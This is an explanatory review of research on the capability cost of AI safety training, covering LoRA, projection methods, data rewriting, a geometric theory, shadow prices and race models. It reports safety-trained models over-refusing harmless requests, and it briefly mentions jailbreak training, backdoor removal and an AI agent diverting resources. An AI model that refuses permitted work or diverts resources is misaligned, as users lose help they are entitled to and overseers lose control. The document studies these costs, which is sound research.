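In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) paired with safe responses. They compared LoRA with training all the weights.

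| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | All weights | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | All weights | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | All weights | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
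| | LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

For Llama, the two methods are almost equally safe, so about 44 of the 45 points lost on MMLU were due to the method. The average price falls from 2.5 MMLU points per percentage point of harm to 0.06. The fully trained model probably hadn't forgotten the answers, since it scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests.

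The Qwen and Mistral results are less clear. LoRA left 7–8% of jailbreaks working, and blocking those may require giving up some of the accuracy it preserved. Mistral also lost 3.5 points on MMLU even with LoRA.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same direct-refusal data that had badly hurt reasoning in *Safety Tax*. On three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning scores close to their original level, even at rank 1. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on coding, as did the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks.

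LoRA doesn't always help. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, safety training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 67.3 to 57.1 with full fine-tuning and to 51.2 with LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found LoRA ineffective at preserving instruction following. In their simplified model, the damage is proportional to the unneeded rank divided by the number of dimensions the skill occupies, so a complex skill such as mathematical reasoning suffers less than a simpler one. This could explain part of the disagreement with Mou and colleagues, who mostly tested knowledge, mathematics and coding. But they also tested open-ended conversation, where their Llama model lost less than 2%.

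Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to safety occupying its own directions in the weights. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights and found that the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. They compared only the top eight of the thousands of directions in a large weight matrix, so the LoRA update could still interfere with skills that depend on the others. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions with the strongest effect on behaviour amplify both usefulness and harmfulness, and finds no separate subspace for safety. LoRA can evidently avoid a lot of damage, but the reason is less clear.

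### Steering updates away from general skills

Projection methods let training change many directions but remove the part of each update that would affect general skills. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run a model on 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code, and record the inputs K to each layer. They then allow only weight changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. Since

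(W + Δ)K = WK,

each layer gives the same output as before on those prompts. In practice, few directions are completely unused, so the method, NSPO, also allows changes in directions the prompts barely use.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with eight other methods. On Llama-3-8B, the method closest to NSPO in safety was DPO trained on safety labels alone. NSPO was at least as safe as DPO on six of seven tests, and the difference on the seventh was within the spread between runs. DPO reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 75.4% to 62.6%, while NSPO scored 76.4%, so the whole loss was avoidable.

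On AlpacaEval, however, both methods lost about three points from a starting win rate of 96.2%. This loss is a better candidate for a cost of the requirement itself, but NSPO lost nothing on the same test with Qwen2.5-7B.

Their results for Safe RLHF show that a shadow price from a single method can be misleading. Safe RLHF made Llama less safe on all seven safety tests and less capable on all seven general tests, so the run's final multiplier wasn't the price of an improvement in safety.

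NSPO also drops the KL penalty. The same reinforcement learning with neither the penalty nor the projection made models safe but much less capable, while adding the penalty kept the capability but lost much of the safety. NSPO did better than both, probably because a KL penalty discourages every change in behaviour, including changes in how the model responds to harmful requests. NSPO still has a trade-off, since using more prompts to define the protected directions preserved more capability but made the models less safe.

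OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protects skills using gradients, which show how a small change in the weights would affect a loss. It calculates one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, from about 200 examples each, and removes any component of the safety update that lies in the space they span. It recalculates the gradients during training because they change as the model does.

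Ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9, while the same training with OGPSA kept it at 64.0 with similar safety scores. But MMLU fell from 73.5 to 70.6 with OGPSA, and only to 72.1 without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, OGPSA recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but the model was less safe on two of the four safety tests, so the comparison doesn't show that all 14 points were avoidable.

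The paper's headline measure for Llama, an average gain over ten tests, rises from 19.7% to 33.0%. The measure averages relative changes, so an increase from 1.90% to 3.28% on SimpleQA, a very hard factual test, counts as a 73% gain. The difference on SimpleQA alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, so the scores on individual tests are much better evidence.

Training also takes longer with OGPSA. Supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, so the method replaces some of the performance tax with a development tax.

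### Removing only the conflict

NSPO and OGPSA remove the part of a safety update that would affect general skills, even when it would improve them. Suppose the direction that most improves safety is (3, 4) and the direction that most improves reasoning is (1, 0). The safety update would improve reasoning too, but OGPSA removes the part that does so and leaves (0, 4).

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove the shared component only when it is harmful. If g_s and g_r are the safety and reasoning gradients, the corrected safety gradient is

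g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) g_r / ‖g_r‖².

This projection leaves (3, 4) unchanged but turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4). The method combines it with reinforcement learning on safety, reasoning and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the rewards depend on whether the model assesses the request's safety, avoids harmful content, answers consistently with its reasoning and offers useful alternatives.

The table compares SAVeR² with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, given a single safety reward. Capability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and safety is the average of eight scores.

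| DeepSeek reasoning model | Capability before | After GRPO | After SAVeR² | Safety, GRPO | Safety, SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 78.7 | 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 82.1 | 94.3 |

SAVeR² was safer and more capable at every model size, so GRPO's losses were largely avoidable. Some individual scores still fell. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, a difference of ten problems out of 166 that could be noise. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

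SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems, which may have hidden a loss from safety training, so these results don't prove that the tax is close to zero. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same reasoning problems without safety training.

The projection's contribution is also uncertain. Removing it from the 7B model's training lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 2.5 points and the number of LiveCodeBench problems solved by two, and both differences are within the noise. Sun and colleagues prove that the projection prevents first-order conflict with the average reasoning objective, but individual skills can still get worse, and larger steps can do damage that a first-order calculation misses.

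Research on the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe, suggests that gradient conflict is only part of the cause. In one experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks succeeded 83% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples. When the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict were used instead, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time.

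### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, change the training data instead of the update rule. They suspected that models lose reasoning ability when trained to imitate text unlike their own. In their method, DGR, the model rephrases each safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite rambles or comments on the task, DGR keeps the original text.

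They compared DGR with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. The table shows results for s1.1-7B on direct-refusal data. Accuracy is the average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests. The average price is in points of accuracy per percentage point of harm removed.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 55.1 | – |
| Original data, all weights | 18.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
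| Rewritten data, all weights | 48.7 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Rewritten data, LoRA | 59.2 | 4.7 | −0.03 |

Rewriting the data recovered 30 of the 39 points lost, with almost no increase in harm. Adding LoRA, applied to a compressed copy of the model, recovered the rest. Meeting the requirement at 4.7% harm therefore caused no measurable loss on these tests, though reducing harm further to 1.2% might still cause some.

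DGR without LoRA left larger losses of 13.7 and 15.5 points on two other safety datasets. On s1.1-32B, it reduced the loss from 21.4 to 8.3 points, but the average safety score was 93.9% instead of 97.0%. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore have come from weaker safety.

The results don't fully establish that unfamiliar text is the cause. Xie and colleagues show that accuracy falls as a model's answers to mathematics problems become less like its original answers, but a model that starts giving bad answers would show the same pattern. Rewriting the data gives better evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. However, it may also lengthen the one-line reasoning in the direct-refusal data, and very short reasoning could itself be the problem.

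### The loss on harmless requests

Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. After training on the original direct-refusal data, it answered only 50% of them.

SAVeR² has the same weakness. The DeepSeek model it started from wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests on average across three tests. SAVeR² training raised that rate to 47.7% without harmless prompts and to 22.3% with them. Including harmless prompts also lowered the safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%.

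By these figures, raising safety from the original 51.7% to 96.1% added 0.4 percentage points of over-refusal per point of safety, and raising it further to 99.0% added 8.6 per point. If both versions were on the frontier, the shadow price of safety, measured in over-refusal, would be about 20 times as high for the last few points as for the earlier ones. But better data had already halved over-refusal with a small loss of safety, and still better data might reduce it further.

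### Young's geometric theory

Experiments can show that a loss was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) tries to calculate the unavoidable loss from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of these representations. Training shifts the representation by a vector δ whose length is at most B, a limit that stands in for the KL penalty. The changes in safety and in a capability, ΔS and ΔC, are the components of δ along their respective directions.

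If the angle between the two directions is α, the most safety available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of capabilities. With one capability, τ = cos² α. Setting ΔC to zero gives the free safety gain,

B√(1 − τ).

If τ is 0.04, the developer can get 98% of the maximum safety gain with no change in capability. If τ is 0.5, the developer can still get 71%. So even when safety and capability overlap moderately, the developer can improve safety a lot without changing capability, which fits the success of projection methods.

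Young points out that such fits aren't evidence for this theory specifically, because any model with adjustable overlap would also fit. Some of the fits are also loose. For example, Young calculates that a rank-8 update in 4,096 dimensions would overlap with a random capability by 8/4,096, or 0.2%, and compares this with losses "within 1%" in the LoRA experiments of Mou and colleagues. But overlap and loss of accuracy are different quantities, and Mistral's MMLU score fell by 6%.

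### The missing sign

Squaring the projection removes its sign, so τ is the same whether safety and capability conflict or help each other. The next table shows what happens if the developer moves straight along the safety direction, which gives the maximum safety gain of B.

| cos α | τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.98B | +0.2B |
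| −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.98B | −0.2B |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71B | +0.71B |
| −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71B | −0.71B |

When the cosine is positive, keeping capability unchanged is a mistake, because the developer could improve both safety and capability. The free gain is then B, and it is B√(1 − τ) only when the cosine is zero or negative. OGPSA has this flaw when it removes helpful components, but SAVeR² does not.

The shadow price depends on the sign too. If a developer requires a safety gain of s and uses the rest of the budget to improve capability, differentiating the frontier gives a price of

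s sin α / √(B² − s²) − cos α

for s between B cos α and B. At s = 0.8B, the price is 0.24 units of capability per unit of safety when α is 45°, and 1.65 when α is 135°. Young's τ is 0.5 in both cases. A tax rate of zero doesn't mean a price of zero either. At 90°, the price is 1.33, because improvements in safety and capability compete for the same limited change to the model.

The problem is clearest at α = 0, where the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Yet Young calls this trade-off "linear and unavoidable", a description that fits α = 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. The revised version of 3 March 2026 has a corollary on "negative tax", in which improving capability also improves safety. But it keeps the description of α = 0 and still states that any safety gain requires a loss of capability when τ is 1.

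Young may have been thinking of the angle between a capability and a danger. If knowledge of chemistry and the ability to make a dangerous compound share a direction, removing the danger does remove the knowledge. But the safety direction is then at 180° from the capability. Using the signed cosine instead of τ would fix the problem for a single capability. Young already keeps the signs in a later theorem about conflicts between two safety goals.

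### Whether the tax shrinks in larger models

Young also splits the tax rate into two parts. Some overlaps come from the tasks themselves, as in the chemistry example or in the skills shared by persuasion and manipulation. Others arise because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If the capabilities unrelated to safety have random directions,

τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d,

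where τ₀ is the intrinsic part, m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. With τ₀ = 0.04 and m = 100, increasing d from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers τ from 0.064 to 0.052. No increase in d would bring it below 0.04. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to d, the part due to crowding doesn't shrink at all.

A random capability direction is as likely to help safety as to conflict with it. Because m/d leaves out the sign, it counts accidental benefits as part of the tax.

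Young ran no experiments and left the main test, plotting the tax on each task against model dimension, to future work. Several other studies are relevant to the prediction, but none measures τ.

The closest study is *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a preregistered study of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale modelled the training effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as proportional to a power of model size. The exponent was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the dispositions that models state. With an exponent of 0.48, a model 144 times as large needs about 11 times as much effort, so effort shrinks relative to model size. The results for sycophancy and for removing a planted backdoor were inconclusive. The differences between risks are consistent with some parts of the alignment tax shrinking and others not, but Canale measured training effort,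 not lost capability.

The OGPSA experiments included three sizes of Qwen2.5. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered IFEval by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. The loss per point gained on a safety test was 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15, so it didn't fall with size. These small differences could be noise, and the losses come from the fine-tuning method as well as the safety requirement. Bai and colleagues found earlier that small models lost capability while large ones didn't, but that finding has the same limitation.

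*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that the tax is an artefact of ignoring model width, which is the d in Young's formula. In the Pythia family, dividing benchmark scores by width changed a correlation between capabilities from −0.99 to +0.96. But dividing both scores by a number that grows from model to model can produce this reversal by itself. For example, three models with relative widths of 1, 2 and 4 might score 40, 50 and 60 on one test and 60, 50 and 40 on another, which gives a correlation of −1. Dividing by width changes the scores to 40, 25 and 15 on the first test and 60, 25 and 10 on the second, and the correlation becomes +0.99.

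Comparing released models of different sizes won't answer the question either. *aiXamine* (2026) found that a model's balance of safety and usefulness depended mainly on its post-training, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to size.

To test the theory directly, researchers would estimate the safety and capability directions in several sizes of one model family before safety training, and use the signed angles to predict the loss on each task. They would then train every model to the same harm rate with at least two methods. If the better method's losses matched the predictions at every size, the theory would have passed a serious test. If an even better method avoided those losses at the same harm rate, the safety requirement would not have made them necessary.

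## Using prices in decisions and recognising when they mislead

A sound shadow price measures the trade-off between capability and safety that the best available training method offers near the current limit. That is enough for most decisions, even though a developer can't prove that the loss of capability is unavoidable.

### Comparing two requirements

Suppose the developer in the running example also limits responses that reveal private data. The harm limit is 4% and its price is 1.6 points of accuracy per percentage point. The privacy limit is 10% and its price is 0.4, rising by 0.2 with each point of tightening. If the two harms are equally bad and a percentage point means the same number of responses for both, the developer can loosen the harm limit by one point and tighten the privacy limit by one. Total harm stays the same, and accuracy rises by about 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 points. The exact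 gain is 1.05 because both prices change as the limits move.

Further shifts are worthwhile until the two prices are equal. Here that happens after four points, when both prices are 1.2 and accuracy is 2.4 points higher than at the start.

If the harms are not equally bad, the developer has to divide each price by the severity of the harm before comparing them. Suppose a harmful response is five times as bad as a privacy leak. The harm limit's price is then 1.6/5 = 0.32 points of accuracy per unit of severity, which is lower than the privacy limit's 0.4, so the developer should instead tighten the harm limit and loosen the privacy limit.

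### Choosing the limit

A developer can use the same reasoning to set a single limit, tightening it until the price equals the value of preventing one more percentage point of harm. If that value is 1.2 points of accuracy, the best budget in the running example is 8%. If it is more than 2 points, the best budget is zero, because the price never rises above 2.

The value of preventing a point of harm has to come from evidence about the consequences of harmful responses and a judgement about how much risk the developer may impose on other people, not from the price. But the price can expose inconsistency. A developer who chooses a 4% budget acts as if preventing a point of harm were worth 1.6 points of accuracy. If the same developer stops tightening the limit on another, equally bad harm at a price of 0.2, at least one of the two limits is set at the wrong level.

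### Letting the limit adjust to its price

Developers often have to choose a limit before they know its price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training adjust the limit. The developer sets a provisional limit and a function h(u), which says how bad it would be to loosen that limit by u. Training then looks for the relaxation at which

h′(u) = λ.

At that point, loosening the limit a little more would improve the objective by exactly as much as it would raise the relaxation cost.

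If the provisional budget in the running example is 4% and h(u) = 0.2u², the marginal cost of relaxation is 0.4u and the shadow price is 1.6 − 0.1u. These are equal at u = 3.2, so training settles at a budget of 7.2%, a shadow price of 1.28 and an accuracy of 66.8%.

The algorithm adds one step to dual ascent. After each round of training, it increases the relaxation u if the multiplier is above h′(u), the marginal cost of relaxation, and decreases u if the multiplier is below it. This also deals with limits that no model can meet, by relaxing them. In the LARA experiment, a cost limit of −5 was impossible to meet, and the multiplier was already 17.4 at −4.5. With a provisional limit of −5 and h(u) = 1.1u², the limit would settle near −4.25, where the multiplier and h′(u) are both about 1.7.

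If h(u) is a straight line and the model doesn't do better than the provisional limit, the line's slope acts as a fixed penalty, like the cap on multipliers in *Everywhere Learning*. If h is curved, the final multiplier also depends on how hard the requirement is to meet.

In one experiment, Hounie and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that had to stay accurate when handwritten digits were rotated, shifted or rescaled, although each dataset contained only some of these changes. On the dataset of shifted digits, the fixed requirements lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.7%, while the adjustable ones raised it to 95.2%.

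In another experiment with adjustable limits, many clients jointly trained one classifier, and no client's loss was supposed to exceed the average by more than a small margin. Training relaxed this limit most for clients with many examples of rare classes, which allowed their losses to rise further above the average. When clients were ranked by accuracy, 77% to 94% of the ranks had higher accuracy than with a fixed limit, depending on the dataset. The largest gain in each test was between 1.5 and 4.8 points, but the largest drop was between 9 and 23 points.

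The same pattern could be dangerous in a language model. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues give each prompt its own relaxation, and with a quadratic cost the largest relaxations go to the prompts where enforcing the limit lowers performance most. In the earlier pathogen example, eliminating a severe answer lowered accuracy 50 times as much as eliminating a mild one, so a relaxation cost that ignored severity would loosen the limit on pathogens first. *Resilient Control* (Chamon, Amice and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of this work, cautions that the only sensible course for critical requirements may be to plan for the worst case and relax nothing. A developer can follow that advice by fixing the limits on severe harms and letting only the others adjust.

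### Scoring models with a price

A shadow price can also become part of a test. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,000 questions. A model should answer half of them and decline the rest, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. An unnecessary refusal loses C points, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on how serious the mistake would be.

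C is derived from the limited capacity of customer support, since each unnecessary refusal leaves a user who may need support's help. Maximising utility within that capacity is a linear programme, and C is the multiplier on the capacity limit. If support has spare capacity, C is zero.

A model that is right with probability p should answer whenever p − (1 − p)L is at least −C, which means

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

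The table shows the lowest confidence at which the model should answer.

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | C = 0 | C = 2 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 86% | 57% |

Lei and colleagues use C = 2 and compare 20 models on a utility score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher utility score (0.82 versus 0.73).

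The value of C is an assumption, since nobody measured the capacity of a real support team. L is scaled so that the median question has L = 2. With C = 2, an unnecessary refusal on such a question is as bad as a wrong answer, so the model should answer even if it is almost certainly wrong. The ranking of models barely changes for C between 0.5 and 4, but it changes noticeably from 8 upwards. A company with a real support team should choose the C at which unnecessary refusals just fill the team's capacity. That value will differ between models, because some need to refuse more often than others.

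### Converting prices into compute, time and money

Points of accuracy mean little to someone who sets budgets or release dates. But a loss of accuracy can be converted into compute, which Leike proposed as a measure of the alignment tax, and then into money or time. Suppose each doubling of training compute raises accuracy by 4 points. Making up for a loss of 1.6 points then takes 0.4 doublings, or 32% more compute. This adds $16 million to a $50 million training run. If the developer's supply of compute doubles every six months, waiting for the extra compute takes about 2.4 months.

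These are different ways to express the same loss, so adding them together would count it more than once. Converting a loss into compute also fails when more compute wouldn't repair it. For example, a larger model may still refuse a harmless question about chemistry.

Safety measures that use extra compute can be affordable if they apply only where they matter. Suppose a special check makes an action 100 times as expensive, and only 0.1% of an AI agent's actions need it. The total is

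0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099,

an overhead of about 10%. This depends on finding the right 0.1%. If the developer has to check 1% of actions to be sure of catching them, the overhead is 99%. The price of a safety measure can therefore depend more on how well the developer identifies risky actions than on the measure itself.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Delays are harder to convert, because delaying one step of development doesn't delay the outcome by the same amount. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

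Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller figure from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By this estimate, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks measures what Anthropic gives up commercially, while 2 to 3 days measures one possible benefit, the postponement of dangerous capabilities. The main benefit Amodei mentions is time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Dividing six weeks by 2 or 3 days would give a high price for the postponement but would leave out everything Anthropic achieves in those six weeks.

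Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Here too the result depends on the outcome counted. Lifland gives these median delays, assuming that the rule stays in force as AI automates more and more research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
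|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The first 14 days of waiting therefore each add about 2.6 days of delay on average, and the next 46 each add about 1.9. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model.

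### Limits with a price of zero

A safety requirement that doesn't reduce accuracy today may do so when people use the model differently. Suppose 1% of requests are risky and the most accurate model in the running example responds harmfully to 20% of them, or 0.2% of all requests. If the limit is 0.25%, the model already meets it, so the shadow price is zero.

The company then launches a product that raises the share of risky requests to 5%. The same model would now respond harmfully to 1% of all requests. To stay within the limit, the developer has to ensure that the model responds harmfully to at most 5% of risky requests, which lowers accuracy by 11.25 points. The price of zero was correct when the developer calculated it, but the developer could not have predicted this loss from it.

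The developer should therefore report how much of the budget is unused and which changes would use it up. In this case, the limit binds once 1.25% of requests are risky. The developer can check for such changes with the sampling calculation in *One-Shot Safety Alignment*, giving risky prompts more weight in the average and recalculating the multiplier without training another model.

### Large changes

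Local prices can also be badly inaccurate for large changes, and an economic model of AI development provides an example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. This probability equals 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so H is about 1.39.

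At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083. If all the labs followed a common rule, the period would last 69 months, 51 more than at racing speed. Multiplying 0.083 by 51 gives a predicted reduction of 4.2, three times the hazard there is to remove. The actual reduction is 1.34, which leaves a 4.1% probability of catastrophe. Averaged over the 51 months, each month of delay lowers H by 0.026, less than a third as much as the first.

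Here the slope exaggerates the benefit of a large change. When the trade-off curve is concave, the slope understates the loss from tightening the limit, so the developer also needs the price at the new limit. If we take the deliberately high multipliers in the LARA results at face value, tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 loses at least 0.4 units, based on the price at −4.25, and at most 4.3 units, based on the price at −4.5.

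### Requirements that interact

Where the trade-off curve is smooth, the prices of several requirements add up for small changes. They may not add up for larger changes or at a corner of the curve.

When requirements overlap, their individual prices can mislead. Suppose the developer limits both help with phishing and help with malware to 4%, and every change that reduces one reduces the other equally. Tightening either limit by one point lowers accuracy by 1.65 points, and tightening both lowers it by the same 1.65, not 3.3. Loosening only one doesn't raise accuracy, because the other still binds. Training could end with multipliers of 0.8 and 0.8, or 1.5 and 0.1, since any pair that adds up to 1.6 is valid. A developer who saw 1.5 and 0.1 might loosen the first limit by a point and tighten the second by a point, expecting to gain 1.4 points of accuracy, but accuracy would fall by 1.65 points.

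Other requirements conflict. A limit on harmful responses pushes a model to refuse more, while a limit on unnecessary refusals pushes it to refuse less. Suppose tightening them by x and y points from where they start to bind lowers accuracy by

0.05(x + y)².

Tightening either limit alone by four points lowers accuracy by 0.8, but tightening both lowers it by 3.2, twice the sum of the separate losses.

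A developer can detect either problem by calculating the price of one limit at two settings of the other. In the second example, the price of the harm limit at x = 4 is 0.4 without a refusal limit and 0.8 when y is also 4. Adding the separate losses is reasonable if the price barely changes, but if it changes a lot, the developer should train at least one model with both limits tightened before committing to either.

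### Prices for larger models

A shadow price measured on a small model may not apply to a larger one. The small model may be too weak to give dangerous help with biology, in which case the limit on such help has a price of zero. A larger model may be able to give that help, and the limit would then bind.

A safety tax function describes how the whole requirement changes with capability. For each level of capability, it gives the investment in safety that keeps risk within a chosen tolerance. The tax rate is that investment divided by the investment in capability. An invented example has three generations of a model, with total spending in millions of dollars:

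| Model | Spending on capability | Safety spending needed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Large | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A developer who applied the small model's 10% to the medium one would spend $100 million on safety, a third of what the medium model needs. Applying the medium model's 30% to the large one would waste $2.5 billion.

The shape of the function depends on the problem. If researchers find a lasting solution, the spending needed levels off and the tax rate falls as capability grows. In other cases, such as computer security, every new system creates new ways to attack it, so the spending has to keep rising. The peak tax rate can matter more than the final one. Companies that could agree on a tax of at most 20% would manage the small and large models safely, but not the medium one they would have to build in between.

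Each risk tolerance has its own function, and the gap between two functions is a price. If the medium model needs $200 million of safety spending for a 10% risk and $300 million for a 5% risk, the average price is $20 million per percentage point. A shadow price is the limit of this average as the two tolerances approach each other. It applies to one capability level and one tolerance, so it can't reveal a peak at the next capability level.

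Shadow prices measured on several smaller models help estimate a new model's shadow price only if their trend predicts the shadow price of a larger model that the developer held back as a test. Once the new model exists, the developer can estimate its shadow price directly by sampling its responses before safety training.

### The developer's price and society's

A developer that sets limits for profit will tighten them until the shadow price equals what the company gains from avoiding harm, which can be much less than what everyone gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Similarly, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) notes that a company's AI agent that diverts resources may also harm other firms, and that investors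 may not take that loss into account.

In the running example, suppose avoiding a percentage point of harm is worth 0.8 points of accuracy to the developer and 1.6 to society as a whole. The developer chooses a budget of 12%, while the best budget for society is 4%. Moving from 12% to 4% lowers accuracy by 9.6 points, and avoiding the additional harm is worth 12.8 points to society but only 6.4 to the developer. Both calculations use the same correct shadow prices and differ only in how they value the harm.

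Markets reward some safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on an AI system bear some of the costs of its failures, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among these companies generally raises the provider's investment in safety. But markets reward providers only for preventing harm that their customers bear. A bank will pay for a model that gives its clients fewer wrong answers, but has little commercial reason to pay for one that refuses to help strangers with phishing.

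A loss of capability can also cost the developer and society different amounts. If a stricter limit costs a company $10 million in sales and $8 million of that goes to a competitor, society may lose much less than $10 million. But if the competitor's model is less safe, some of the harm will come from that model instead. A regulator given a company's estimate of its losses should ask how much of the business would go to competitors.

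### Races between developers

Competition can raise a developer's private price for a safety requirement far above the price for the whole industry. Gan's model expresses this price as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard a lab would need to accept one more month of delay. For racing labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Impatience alone would set it at 0.25%, which triples to 0.75% because each of the three labs counts only its own third of the hazard. The rest comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival. If all the labs slowed down together, none would lose its place, and by the same logic a reduction of 0.25% a month would justify the delay.

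A developer can be right that it would lose too much by accepting a delay alone, even though the same delay could be worthwhile if it applied to every developer. In the model, when one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that coordination would bring.

The numbers are illustrative. The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research, so the model isn't evidence that competition is really that strong. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the probability at full speed is 25%. The model also leaves out losses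 to people outside the labs, who would presumably want an even slower pace.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, that racing countries will reduce alignment to the minimum they can manage if it slows their progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this is already happening and points to major labs that closed their safety teams. That is weak evidence, since a company can close a team for other reasons or move its work elsewhere. Anthropic's six-week delay is slight evidence against this claim.

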